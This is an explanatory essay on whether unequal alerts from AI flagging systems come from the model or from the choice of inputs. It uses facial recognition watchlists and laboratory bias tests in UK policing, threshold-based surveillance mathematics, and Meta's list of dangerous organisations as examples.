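# Telling model bias from input-selection bias in AI flagging systems

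## What does a flagging system do, and where can unequal alerts arise?

An AI flagging system is software that checks people, places or text and raises an alert when one seems to need attention. Police forces use facial recognition to look for suspects in a crowd. Tax authorities use scoring software to choose which returns to audit. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, refuse some prompts, which is also a kind of flagging. Some of these systems compare each input with a reference list, such as a set of photographs. Others score it against a pattern learned from past cases.

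Alerts often fall more heavily on one group than on another. Sometimes the cause is biased software, which is what people usually suspect. But alerts also depend on whose faces are on the list and whom the operator checks, and people make those choices before the software runs. An unbiased model can therefore produce very uneven alerts. The two causes need different remedies, and it is impossible to tell them apart from the number of alerts alone.

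### One search, step by step

Live facial recognition is a good first example because its steps are distinct. According to a UK government guide, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), officers first build a watchlist for the operation. This reference list contains photographs of suspects, people wanted by the courts, and people who are missing or vulnerable. A camera on a van or lamppost then films passers-by, and every face it captures becomes a query. Someone chooses the street and the hour, but not the individual passers-by.

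The model turns each face into a numerical template and calculates how similar it is to the templates on the list. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, explains that police set a threshold between 0 and 1 and that the system disregards any similarity score below it. A score above the threshold produces an alert, and an officer then compares the two images and decides whether to approach the person. Lowering the threshold catches more people on the list but also wrongly flags more people who aren't on it.

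The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists live facial recognition operations in London, one per row. On 6 January 2026, officers spent six hours in Ilford High Street with a watchlist of 16,843 entries and a threshold of 0.64. An estimated 18,285 faces passed the camera. If the software compared every face with every entry, it made about 308 million comparisons. It produced 12 alerts, all correct. Officers made seven arrests, recorded another outcome in two cases and took no action in three.

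Other flagging systems follow similar steps. In a retrospective search, the query is a "probe image", such as a still from a shop camera, which an investigator submits after a crime. The list is the Police National Database, which holds roughly 19 million photographs of people in custody. The software returns the most similar faces for a trained operator to review. In a tax system, the query is a return, which the software compares with a learned pattern of past fraud instead of a list.

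Faults can enter at any of these points. In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales published an inspection of retrospective searches. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) relays the findings from the Guardian's coverage. Police had kept custody images they should have deleted (a fault in the list). Users had uploaded probes that were blurred or showed several faces (a fault in the queries). The algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some investigators acted on possible matches without enough further enquiry.

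That last step can fail even when the software has worked. SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026) describes how staff ordered Warren Rajah out of a Sainsbury's in south London after the shop's system raised an alert about someone else. Sainsbury's and its supplier both blamed human error. Rajah would belong in a count of people wrongly confronted, but not in a count of the model's false alerts.

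### The two biases

*Model bias* is a difference in how the model treats groups when the list, the queries and the true answers are alike. It arises at the scoring and threshold steps. A tester can look for it by submitting equally good photographs of people from two groups, none of them on the list, and checking whether the model wrongly matches one group more often. The National Physical Laboratory, a British measurement institute, found a large difference of this kind in the algorithm that searches the Police National Database. According to the technology news site DIGIT, searches wrongly returned a match for 5.5% of Black subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 0.04% of white subjects. The government's *Summary* (2025) of the test attributes the disparity to "a limited set of circumstances", but the rate for Black subjects was still more than a hundred times the rate for white subjects.

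The threshold counts as part of the model, even though the police choose it, because changing it changes how the system treats the same photographs. It can also change the gap between groups, as Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) acknowledges. The developer is therefore not always the cause of model bias. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that forces successfully lobbied to use a system they knew to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects.

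*Input-selection bias* is a difference in alerts that comes from who or what people put on the list or submit for checking. It arises at the first two steps, before any scoring. Essex Police argue that their algorithm does not target anyone, because crime data and intelligence determine who goes on the watchlist. That describes the algorithm fairly, but the watchlist itself could still be uneven. The force collects demographic data on its watchlists only for occasional special analyses, so it cannot routinely check for this.

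Some cases are hard to classify as either model bias or input-selection bias. If one group's probe images are blurrier because they come from worse cameras, the difference lies in the queries, though a better model might handle the blur. If the same camera in the same light produces poorer images of darker skin, it is much less clear which images should count as alike. The human decision that follows an alert belongs to neither category. An officer who follows up alerts about one group more readily than alerts about another adds a disparity that no test of the model or the list would find, so arrest figures are a poor guide to bias in either.

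### Counting the errors

A *false positive* is an alert about someone who is not on the list. A *false negative* is a missed alert, where someone on the list goes by unrecognised. Testers turn these into rates:

- The **false match rate** (FMR) is the share of comparisons between two different people that the model wrongly accepts.
- The **false positive identification rate** (FPIR) is the share of searches for people not on the list that still return a match. One search involves many comparisons, so this rate depends on the length of the list as well as on the model.
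- The **true positive identification rate** (TPIR) is the share of searches for people on the list that return the right person. The remainder are misses or wrong matches.

List length can have a large effect. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that one model had an FPIR of 0.017% with a list of 18,000 images and 0.002% with a list of 1,800.

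The *base rate* is the share of people checked who are on the list or have whatever the system is looking for. The *hit rate* is the share of alerts (or of searches, depending on the source) that turn out to be right. A low false positive rate does not guarantee a high hit rate, because the hit rate also depends on the base rate.

Figures from two British police forces show that hit rates can differ widely even when false positive rates are nearly the same. According to POST, 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct, a hit rate of 99.5%, and the false positive rate was 0.0003%. The British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). That is a hit rate of zero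 and a false positive rate of about 0.0003%, though a single alert is very weak evidence for any rate. Perhaps hardly anyone on the list used those stations, or perhaps some did and the model missed them. The published counts don't show which, because nobody records the people a system fails to recognise. To measure misses, a tester has to know in advance who in the crowd is on the list.

### One even-handed model, a sixfold gap

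Suppose a town has 100,000 residents, of whom 10,000 belong to group A. The police run 10,000 searches, 4,000 of them on members of group A. For simplicity, each search concerns a different resident, and none of the people searched is on the list. The model wrongly flags 1% of the people it checks in each group.

| | Group A | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Searches | 4,000 | 6,000 |
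| False alerts | 40 | 60 |
| False alerts per 1,000 searches | 10 | 10 |
| False alerts per 1,000 residents | 4 | 0.67 |

A resident in group A is six times as likely as anyone else to face a false alert, even though the model has no bias. False alerts per resident equal searches per resident multiplied by false alerts per search. False alerts per search are the same for both groups, so the gap comes entirely from searches per resident, which are 0.4 for group A and about 0.067 for everyone else.

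Hit rates can also differ between groups. Suppose the police also search 40 people from group A and 240 from the rest of the town who are on the list, and the model recognises all of them. Group A then has 80 alerts, half of them correct, and everyone else has 300, 80% of them correct. An officer acting on an alert about a member of group A is much more likely to be stopping the wrong person, even though the model again makes errors at the same rate for both groups. This time the difference comes from the base rate, which is about 1% among the group A searches and about 4% among the others.

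Each denominator suits a different question. Alerts per resident measure the burden on a community, though whether residents are the right benchmark is disputed. False alerts per search of someone not on the list are the right figure for judging the model. The share of alerts that prove wrong matters to the officer about to act on one and to the person the officer is about to stop.

Published figures rarely give all of these, and the choice among them can greatly change the impression. After a five-month trial in Western Australia, police put the error rate at 0.00065%, or nine incorrect alerts in 1.38 million scans. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026) notes that Civil Liberties Australia disputed the calculation method. Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026) divides the same nine errors by the trial's 292 alerts and gets 3.08%.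 Both calculations are correct, but the first measures the risk to a random passer-by and the second measures how often an alert was wrong.

Even with the right denominator, a rate based on very few alerts is unreliable. BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts concerned Black people. That could reflect the model, the makeup of the watchlist, where the vans parked, or chance. The force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. This doesn't establish that the system is fair, and the small sample is a reason to keep investigating.

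### Training data and live inputs

Bias from training data is harder to classify, because people select that data too. Suppose police have recorded more offences in one district only because they patrol it more, and a developer trains a model on those records. The model learns to give higher scores to people from that district, so two cases that differ only in the district will get different scores. This is model bias, even though it began with an uneven selection of records.

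Suppose instead that the developer trains a model on balanced records, and the police then run it mostly on people from the heavily patrolled district. Alerts are still concentrated there, as before, but two otherwise identical cases now get the same score, so this is input-selection bias. The type of bias depends on whether the skew is in the trained model or in the live inputs and the current list when the system raises the alert.

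Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, make a related distinction between the "development population", on which a model is built and tested, and the "use population", on which it is later used. They argue that the term "biased data" covers too many different problems to help much in fixing any of them, and illustrate this with two invented cases. An engineer finds that a smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's, collects more pictures of women, and the problem shrinks. A colleague whose model rates women as weaker job candidates tries the same remedy, but it has no effect because the model's data consists of skewed human ratings, and the added ratings have the same skew.

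Both of those are model bias by the definition above, so knowing that the model is the source is not enough to determine the fix. Model bias can also come from something other than data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists a case in which compressing a model (shrinking it to run with less computing power) reduced its accuracy for minorities.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, asks police to test for bias. Its *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) names technology design, training data and watchlist composition as possible origins of bias. The first two belong to the model and the third to the inputs. The list omits live queries, which caused the entire gap in the town example above.

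### Why the source matters

Finding the source of a disparity does not settle whether the disparity is justified. A watchlist of missing children will produce alerts mostly about children, and few people would object. Other lists are uneven for bad reasons. The High Court ruled in 2012 that the way police retained custody images was unlawful because it treated unconvicted people like convicted ones. Computer Weekly's *UK police continue to hold millions of custody images unlawfully* reports the biometrics commissioner's warning that police could still use such images for facial recognition. If officers have wrongly detained one group more often than another, a database like that exposes the group to more searches for years afterwards. Many lists fall in between, such as a list of people wanted for offences that police pursue harder in some districts than in others. Testing the software cannot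 determine whether that difference in policing is fair.

The source of unequal alerts determines which repairs can work. When the laboratory's test found bias in the database algorithm, the Home Office bought a new one that, at suitable settings, shows no significant variation between demographic groups. Police also reissued guidance to the people who review the matches. Those are reasonable remedies for model bias, but a fairer algorithm would still search the photographs of people whom police never charged. Deleting those photographs would shorten the list and spare some people a false match, but it would not make the old algorithm treat Black and white faces alike.

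## How can a list produce unequal false alerts from an even-handed model?

Each person added to a watchlist gives the software another chance to mistake a passer-by for someone on the list. Face recognition models mostly confuse people of the same sex and race, so the added risk falls mainly on passers-by who share those traits with the new person. A list of mostly men will therefore produce more false alerts about men, even if the model is equally accurate for men and women. Researchers call this the *watchlist imbalance effect*.

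### From one comparison to a whole search

NIST, the US standards institute, tests face recognition algorithms from commercial and academic developers. A short technical note, NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, contains the derivation. Suppose the software compares a face with each of the N entries on the list and raises an alert if any score passes the threshold. Someone who isn't on the list escapes a false alert only if all N comparisons come out right. If every comparison has the same chance of error, the false match rate, then

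$$\mathrm{FPIR} = 1 - (1 - \mathrm{FMR})^N$$

When the FMR is much smaller than 1/N, the rate of false alerts is very nearly N × FMR, so doubling the list roughly doubles the rate. The Corsight figures in the previous section fit this pattern, allowing for rounding.

Now let the chance of error depend on who is being compared with whom. Write FMR<sub>ij</sub> for the chance that the model wrongly matches a person from group i with an entry from group j, and n<sub>j</sub> for the number of entries from group j. A person from group i has to escape a false match with every entry from every group, so

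$$\mathrm{FPIR}_i = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \mathrm{FMR}_{ij})^{n_j} \approx \sum_j \mathrm{FMR}_{ij}\, n_j$$

Multiplying this rate by the number of searches of group i gives the expected number of false alerts about that group. The model and its threshold determine the false match rates within and between groups. Whoever compiles the list determines the n<sub>j</sub>, and whoever decides where to point the camera determines the number of searches.

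NIST considers two extreme cases. In one, the false match rate is the same number, f, for every pair of people. Each group then has an FPIR of f × N whatever the makeup of the list, so a search against a list of 10,000 men is no more likely to return a false match for a man than for a woman. According to NIST, people in the field widely believe this holds for fingerprints and irises. The makeup of the list would still matter to the people on it. If group A supplies 80% of the entries, about 80% of the false matches will point to someone in group A. In a retrospective search, where the police are trying to name an unknown face, they may visit that person.

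At the other extreme, false matches occur only within groups, again at a single rate f. The FPIR for group i is f × n<sub>i</sub>, so a group's risk of false alerts is proportional to the number of its members on the list. Real face recognition falls between the two extremes. NIST notes, for example, that false matches between males and females are fairly common among people aged 12 to 20.

### Equal counts, unequal risks

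Suppose a list holds 8,000 people from group A and 2,000 from group B. The model wrongly matches two members of the same group once in a million comparisons and never matches people across groups. The police scan 10,000 members of A and 40,000 members of B, none of whom are on the list.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| List entries | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| FPIR | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Scans | 10,000 | 40,000 |
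| False alerts | 80 | 80 |
| FPIR with 5,000 entries from each group | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| False alerts with 5,000 entries from each group | 50 | 200 |

At each scan, a member of A is four times as likely as a member of B to trigger a false alert. Each group still had 80 false alerts, because the police scanned four times as many members of B as of A. An auditor who only counted false alerts might well miss the difference in risk.

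Balancing the list equalises the false alert rates but makes the counts unequal. It also raises the total number of false alerts from 160 to 250, because the list now has more entries that resemble people in the larger crowd. A force that judged its system by total mistakes would prefer the unbalanced list.

The model in this example has no bias in the sense used here. It makes errors at the same rate within each group, and swapping the two groups' places on the list would reverse the disparity. But the example depends on the model confusing people only within their own group. If it had the same one-in-a-million chance of confusing any two people, both groups would have an FPIR of 1%, whatever the makeup of the list. The result would be more equal but worse, with 500 false alerts in total, unless the operator chose a stricter threshold.

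### Why faces of the same sex and race score as more alike

Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity*, measured this tendency in five commercial face recognition algorithms. They took 3,324 photographs of 333 volunteers and compared them with older photographs of the same people. As a control, they ran a commercial iris recognition algorithm on images of the volunteers' eyes.

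False matches come from the highest similarity scores between different people, so the researchers looked at the 99th percentile of those scores. In all five face algorithms, the 99th percentile was higher for pairs who shared both sex and race than for pairs who shared neither. The iris algorithm showed no such effect.

A plausible explanation is anatomical. Nose width and shape, for instance, vary on average with sex and ancestry, so two strangers from the same group are more likely to have similar noses. Iris texture, however, forms largely by chance and differs even between one person's two eyes.

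To measure how much the face algorithms relied on such features, Howard and colleagues used principal component analysis, which breaks a table of scores into separate patterns of variation. A minority of the patterns sorted the volunteers by race and sex. This sorting accounted for about 10% of the variation in the face algorithms' scores (6% to 14% across the five algorithms) and less than 2% in the iris algorithm's. Even an effect this small can matter when the list is long, because the list multiplies any increase in the false match rate.

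The researchers then deleted the patterns that sorted people by group and recalculated the scores. Strangers from the same group no longer looked so much more alike than strangers from different groups. Scores for the same person and scores for different people also moved closer together, which means some accuracy was lost, though the researchers thought the loss modest. They concluded that the disparity is "likely avoidable". However, they calculated this from the scores of 333 people and did not test the result against a list of thousands. The finding suggests that developers could build an algorithm with less disparity, but it is weak evidence about how many more wanted people that algorithm would miss.

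An otherwise even-handed model produces unequal rates of false alerts only when the list is uneven and the model confuses members of the same group with one another. Changing either would remove the gap. I classify the result as input-selection bias because balancing the list closes the gap without any change to the model, but the developer is still partly responsible because the model's errors contribute to it.

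(The vocabulary here is a trap. Howard and colleagues use "broad homogeneity" for the tendency of people in the same group to score as more alike. NIST calls false match rates "broadly homogeneous" when group membership makes no difference, which is nearly the opposite.)

### Does the effect appear in practice?

Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch checked the formula against real searches in *The Watchlist Imbalance Effect in Biometric Face Identification* (2021). They used photographs of about 13,000 people from MORPH, an academic face database, and ArcFace, a popular open-source model. They set the threshold so that one in a thousand comparisons between different people would produce a false match.

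The model itself was uneven, with a false match rate of 0.414% between two women, 0.115% between two men and 0.031% between a woman and a man. The researchers then built lists of up to 2,000 people with different proportions of women and men, and repeated the procedure ten times with different selections of people.

These are the results for a list of 100 people. The predictions come from putting the three false match rates into the formula, and the measured values are those predictions minus the errors the researchers report for the formula.

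| Women / men on the list | FPIR for women: predicted | measured | FPIR for men: predicted | measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 90 | 6.7% | 6.2% | 10.1% | 8.8% |
| 25 / 75 | 11.9% | 11.3% | 9.0% | 7.9% |
| 50 / 50 | 20.0% | 17.3% | 7.0% | 6.2% |
| 75 / 25 | 27.3% | 23.0% | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| 90 / 10 | 31.4% | 26.3% | 3.9% | 3.7% |

The loose threshold made these rates far higher than any in the London deployments, so the useful comparison is between rows. With a balanced list, women were almost three times as likely as men to face a false match. When women made up 90% of the list, they were about seven times as likely. When men made up 90%, men had the higher rate, even though the model is much better at telling men apart.

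The pattern was the same for skin colour. In single comparisons, the model wrongly matched two dark-skinned people about eight times as often as two light-skinned people. When dark-skinned people make up 90% of a 100-person list, the formula gives a gap of roughly 24-fold. In the measured results, light-skinned people were at a disadvantage when they made up 90% of the list.

The formula predicted the ratios between groups much better than the rates themselves. On lists of 2,000, it overestimated the rate for women by as much as 24 percentage points. This is likely because the formula gives everyone in a group the same chance of a false match, but some faces resemble many others. False matches are therefore concentrated in the same few searches, and fewer searches produce any. That can't explain the results for light-skinned people, whose measured rates were higher than predicted. Drozdowski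 and colleagues suggest that the database may contain some close lookalikes. They tested only one model on one database, so the sizes of these gaps may differ in other systems.

Biased models are common, too. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 algorithms for NIST in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* and found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. A biased model and an uneven list can compound each other or partly cancel out. In the table above, the gap between women and men is smallest when the list is 75% or 90% male, so roughly equal rates in a live system don't prove that the model is fair.

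NIST (2019) dealt with this in one set of experiments by building lists with equal numbers from two groups. That isolates the model's effect, but it also removes the effect an uneven list would have in use. Any FPIR, including those the National Physical Laboratory measured, depends on the test list as well as the algorithm.

Drozdowski and colleagues mention two possible remedies, padding the list with synthetic faces and varying the threshold by group, but both have serious drawbacks. In the worked example, adding 6,000 synthetic faces from group B would equalise the false-alert rates by raising B's to 0.8%, without lowering A's. A stricter threshold for group A would reduce its false alerts, but the system would miss more wanted people in that group. The stricter threshold would also introduce a deliberate model bias to offset the bias of the list. Removing unjustified entries seems better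 than either remedy, because it lowers the risk for one group without raising it for the other.

### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that a search is just a series of independent comparisons. NIST warns that "a significant minority" of search algorithms don't work that way. Some adjust their scores so that the highest scores between strangers stay at about the same level however long the list is. The FPIR then stays constant as the list grows, and the differences between groups shrink. NIST adds that earlier papers on the watchlist effect left this caveat out.

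In the 2019 tests, Grother and colleagues could detect no difference in false positives between groups for some highly accurate search algorithms. For algorithms that adjust their scores, *FRTE Demographics*, NIST's page of current results, recommends measuring demographic effects in actual one-to-many searches. A buyer can get a first indication by running the same faces against a short list and a long one. If the rate of false alerts barely changes, the formula doesn't apply.

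Even with ordinary algorithms, results from single comparisons are an imperfect guide to searches. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2023) also used MORPH, with three open-source models, and measured how far the right person's score exceeded the highest score for a wrong person. ArcFace separated the right person from the wrong one about equally well for Black and white women in single comparisons, but did noticeably worse for Black women in searches.

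When the researchers gave every group the same number of people and photographs, the differences between groups generally shrank, but the ranking stayed the same. By their figures, balancing narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups by 17% at most, and by almost nothing for one model. So list composition explained little of the disparity in this test. The test differed from Drozdowski's, though, because its lists were less lopsided and it measured results for people on the list, while the watchlist effect concerns people who are not on it.

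### When a system counts coincidences

In face matching, a group's risk of false alerts grows at most in proportion to its presence on the list. The disparity can grow much faster in systems that flag people for matching several items at once. The mathematician Marco Pollanen analyses such systems in his November 2025 paper *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*.

Imagine a system that checks each person against 1,000 indicators, such as having been near the scene of a crime, and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each indicator, and so matches five on average. If the matches are independent, their number closely follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. For an average of λ matches and a threshold of m, the chance of a false alert is

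$$q = 1 - \sum_{j=0}^{m-1} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^j}{j!}$$

Here that comes to 0.0226%, or about 226 false alerts in a city of a million innocent people.

Some people have a higher λ than others because the system collects more data about them or because more of the indicators describe people like them. Each additional match required for a flag multiplies the ratio between the groups' false-alert rates. Pollanen gives the example of two neighbourhoods whose residents match 0.5 and 2 indicators on average. With a threshold of three, the system flags about 1.4% of innocent people in the first and 32% in the second, so a fourfold difference in exposure produces a 23-fold difference in false alerts.

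Pollanen also illustrated this with US census data on 30,162 people. He chose 15 indicators, including high income, long working hours, a graduate degree and foreign birth, and treated everyone as innocent. Asian and Pacific Islander men matched 3.68 indicators on average and Black women 1.49, a 2.5-fold difference. At a threshold of three matches, the system flagged 69.6% of these men and 16.9% of these women, about a fourfold gap. The gap was 107-fold at a threshold of seven.

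The ratio of 107 is fragile. The published rates and group sizes imply that at seven matches the system flagged 46 of the 601 men and one of the 1,399 women, so flagging one more woman would have halved the ratio. The general pattern is more reliable, since putting the two averages into the Poisson formula gives a ratio of about 3.8 at three matches and 90 at seven.

A wider ratio doesn't necessarily mean more harm. When the threshold rose from three to seven, the difference between the groups fell from about 53 percentage points to less than 8, and both groups had far fewer false alerts. Someone who cares about the total burden on the men would choose seven.

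Pollanen argues that only equal surveillance can eliminate such disparities and that adjusting the threshold can't. The mathematics supports this only for a single threshold that applies to everyone. Separate thresholds could bring the rates roughly into line, as he acknowledges, but he reasonably objects that they would merely write the unequal exposure into the rules. They would also make it harder to catch real offenders in the more exposed group.

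Pollanen presents the census example only as an illustration, and it is not evidence about any real surveillance system. It does show that the ranking of groups depends heavily on the choice of indicators. He picked several that are common among well-paid professionals, and a list built around unemployment or rented housing might well have put different groups at the top.

### A list of organisations

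Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, keeps a list of "dangerous organizations and individuals" and restricts what users may say about them. Here the queries are posts, and an alert can lead to the removal of a post or a penalty on an account. The Intercept's *Revealed* published a snapshot of the list in 2021. The snapshot contained well over 4,000 names, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook's List of 4,000 Banned Entities Includes Hate Groups, Criminals*. According to Just Security's *So What Does Facebook Take Down*, Muslim, Arab and South Asian groups and individuals dominate the list's terrorism section and the US government's own lists.

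In May 2021 violence broke out in Israel and the Palestinian territories, and Palestinian users complained that Meta was suppressing their posts. Meta commissioned a review from BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights. BSR (2022) found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and that its systems had proactively detected potential violations in Arabic at a much higher rate. It found several instances of unintentional bias but no evidence of intentional bias.

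Some causes lie in the list and the rules attached to it. BSR points out that legal designations of terrorist organisations focus disproportionately on groups that identify as Muslim, and that Meta's policy incorporates US designations. Hamas was on the list and also governed Gaza. The policy made no exception for praising a listed organisation in its role as a government, so Palestinians could break the rules with kinds of political speech that Israelis could use freely. Violations also carried especially steep penalties. Civil society groups told BSR that Meta had left some violent Israeli extremist groups off the list.

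Many of the resulting removals would have been correct under Meta's rules, unlike in the face recognition examples, where the uneven list produced mistakes. In an accuracy test, removing a post about Hamas's record in government would count as a success, so the test would not reveal the disparity.

The list also led to outright errors. During the crisis, a worker at a contractor was copying terms from an updated US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. The worker added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags, and Meta's search results stopped showing it. People widely used the hashtag for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam. A better classifier wouldn't have helped, because blocking a hashtag doesn't involve judging what a post means.

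BSR attributed other parts of the disparity to the classifiers, the models that flag posts likely to break the rules. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so equally hostile posts had different chances of detection. That helps explain why Meta also missed more violations in Hebrew. BSR thought the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect, which is less common than others. The classifiers were trained on human reviewers' decisions, so they would have reproduced the mistakes of reviewers who didn't understand the dialect. BSR offered this as a possible cause for Meta to investigate and did not publish error rates to support it.

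Human review also contributed to the errors. Meta may have sent Arabic posts to reviewers who didn't know the relevant dialect, whereas Hebrew reviewers were very likely to understand the language and context. Matching posts to reviewers by dialect would reduce those errors without changing the list or the classifiers.

BSR attributed the gap in detection rates "in large part" to the legal designations and the missing Hebrew classifier together. It did not estimate how much each contributed, and lacked the data to do so. Its comparison accounted for the number of Arabic and Hebrew speakers, but nobody knew how often posts in each language broke the rules. Error rates were also hard to compare. Internal documents described in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT* contained no measure of "policy precision" for Hebrew, although Meta replied that it had several ways of measuring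 accuracy in that language.

Meta has since changed both its list policy and its classifiers. Meta (2024) reports that it narrowed its ban on "praise" to "glorification", allowed more political discussion of listed groups and revised its process for removing names, which now covers every category of entry on the list. Organisations that the US government designates as terrorist are not eligible for that process, so it cannot correct much of the imbalance BSR described. Meta has also launched a hostile speech classifier for Hebrew. Meta (2025) adds that in November 2024 it began to prioritise routing Arabic posts to reviewers likely to know the dialect.

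A few days before that month began, twelve civil society groups complained in a joint letter, ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024), that Meta was still removing too much content about Palestine and too little hostile speech in Hebrew. In its 2025 update, the last on the review, Meta predicts fewer errors in Arabic but gives no error rates for Arabic or Hebrew.

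## Does passing a laboratory bias test clear a deployed system?

A laboratory can isolate model bias by sending people from different groups past the same cameras and comparing them with a list containing equal numbers from each group. Essex Police's live facial recognition software passed such a test. But in a separate trial on the streets of Chelmsford, it recognised Black people on the list more often than white people. The laboratory result is weaker evidence than it sounds because it rested on only seven false alerts and the test list was very different from the lists the force uses.

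### How the laboratory ran the test

Essex Police use Apollo 4, software from the Israeli company Corsight. The National Physical Laboratory reports its test of the software in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). The laboratory reused 2022 video from its earlier test of NeoFace, the algorithm that the Metropolitan Police use (National Physical Laboratory, 2023).

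The video comes from five police deployments, four in London and one in Cardiff. The 401 recruits were actors, extras and police cadets who mingled with the crowd and walked past the cameras about ten times each, giving the software nearly 4,000 chances to recognise them. About 132,000 members of the public also passed, but the laboratory discarded any alerts about them because it had no record of who they were.

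Staff then ran the video through the software with two lists. One included the participants' own photographs, to measure how often the software recognised them. The other left those photographs out, so any alert about a participant had to be false. Both lists contained about 180,000 custody images from the Metropolitan Police, with roughly 30,000 each of Asian women, Asian men, Black women, Black men, white women and white men.

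No group could have more false alerts merely because the list contained more people like them. Any gap between the six groups therefore comes from the model or from chance. These are the false positive identification rates (FPIR) at three thresholds, on a scale where Essex Police use 55:

| Group | Participants | FPIR at 45 | FPIR at 50 | FPIR at 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 53 | 0.75% | 0% | 0% |
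| Asian men | 45 | 0.67% | 0.44% | 0.22% |
| Black women | 60 | 5.02% | 2.67% | 0.83% |
| Black men | 51 | 1.76% | 0.59% | 0.20% |
| White women | 82 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| White men | 86 | 0.23% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone, including 24 people of mixed or other ethnicity | 401 | 1.20% | 0.52% | 0.17% |

The laboratory found statistically significant differences at thresholds of 50 and below, meaning that chance would rarely produce gaps so large. At a threshold of 40, the rate was 10.24% for Black women and 0.24% for white women. The model clearly treats groups differently at those settings.

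The gaps between age groups are harder to interpret. At a threshold of 45, participants aged 21 to 29 had a rate of 3.23%, against 0.20% for those over 41. But the laboratory had not balanced the list by age, and half of the custody images showed people between 22 and 40. A 25-year-old participant was therefore compared with many more entries of a similar age than a 65-year-old was, which may explain part of the gap.

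### Seven false alerts from three people

The laboratory judged the software "equitable" at a threshold of 55. Only three participants had any false alerts at that threshold, seven in total. The averages imply that one Black woman set off five of them, and a Black man and an Asian man set off one each.

Under the laboratory's criteria, software passes if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, or if they are significant but too small to matter in use. For the second criterion, the laboratory used a guideline from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, that the FPIR should be below 1 in 1,000. At a threshold of 55, the software passed on the first criterion. This means only that the test did not detect a gap, and the laboratory acknowledges that there were too few false alerts at this threshold to reveal one.

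The test could have missed even a ninefold gap between the groups. If 1.8% of Black people and 0.2% of white people were prone to false alerts under these conditions, a test would need roughly 600 people from each group to have an 80% chance of a significant result, by the standard sample-size formula. This one had 111 Black participants and 168 white participants.

The results at lower thresholds suggest that the gap persists at 55. Raising the threshold by 3.5 points roughly halved the overall FPIR. If it did the same for each group, the rates at 40 (6.98% for Black participants and 0.30% for white participants) would lead to about four false alerts about Black participants and 0.26 about white participants at 55. The test recorded six and none. The absence of false alerts about white participants is therefore what one would expect if the software were still 23 times as likely to flag a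 Black participant wrongly. This evidence is only suggestive, because the rates might not fall equally fast in every group and the alerts at each threshold come from the same people.

The laboratory had no such difficulty with the algorithm that searches the Police National Database. That test, which the Home Office disclosed in December 2025, produced wrong matches for 5.5% of Black subjects and 0.04% of white subjects. At a rate of 5.5%, a hundred searches yield five or six errors on average, so even a modest sample can expose a gap that large. A stricter system makes fewer errors, which benefits the people it scans but leaves a tester with less evidence about who is affected by them.

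Bot Mutiny reports that the November 2026 inspection of retrospective searches also found that some investigators did not know a match was intelligence to follow up, not evidence. Wilding and Booth give an example of what can go wrong in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. Police arrested a man for a burglary 100 miles away, in a city he had never visited, after retrospective software confused him with another man of South Asian heritage.

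### From 180,000 images to 2,000

Essex Police typically put about 2,000 people on a watchlist. The laboratory estimated the false alert rate for shorter lists by dividing its results by 10 for a list of 18,000 people and by 100 for a list of 1,800. At a setting of 55, this reduces the overall rate of 0.17% to about 1 in 5,700 for the list of 18,000 and 1 in 57,000 for the list of 1,800. The laboratory assumed that shortening the list would not change how often the software recognises people who are on it.

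List length can also change the verdict. At a threshold of 50, the estimated false-alert rate for Black women is 0.267% with 18,000 images on the list and 0.027% with 1,800. The laboratory called the software inequitable with the longer list, because the rate exceeded 1 in 1,000, and equitable with the shorter list, because it did not. The model and the ratio between the groups' rates are the same in both cases. The "equitable" verdict means that false alerts are rare enough with the shorter list for the difference between groups to do little harm. That is a reasonable standard for deciding whether to use a system, but it does not show that the model treats the groups equally.

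The scaled figures also assume that the shorter list has the same makeup as the long one, which was about one-third Black. Black people's risk of a false alert would rise or fall with their share of the list, for the reasons given in the previous section.

An average also does not describe the risk to any one person. If the woman with five false alerts resembles just one of the 180,000 images, a random list of 1,800 would usually leave that image out, and she could walk past all day without being flagged. If the list included it, the system would flag her about every second time she passed.

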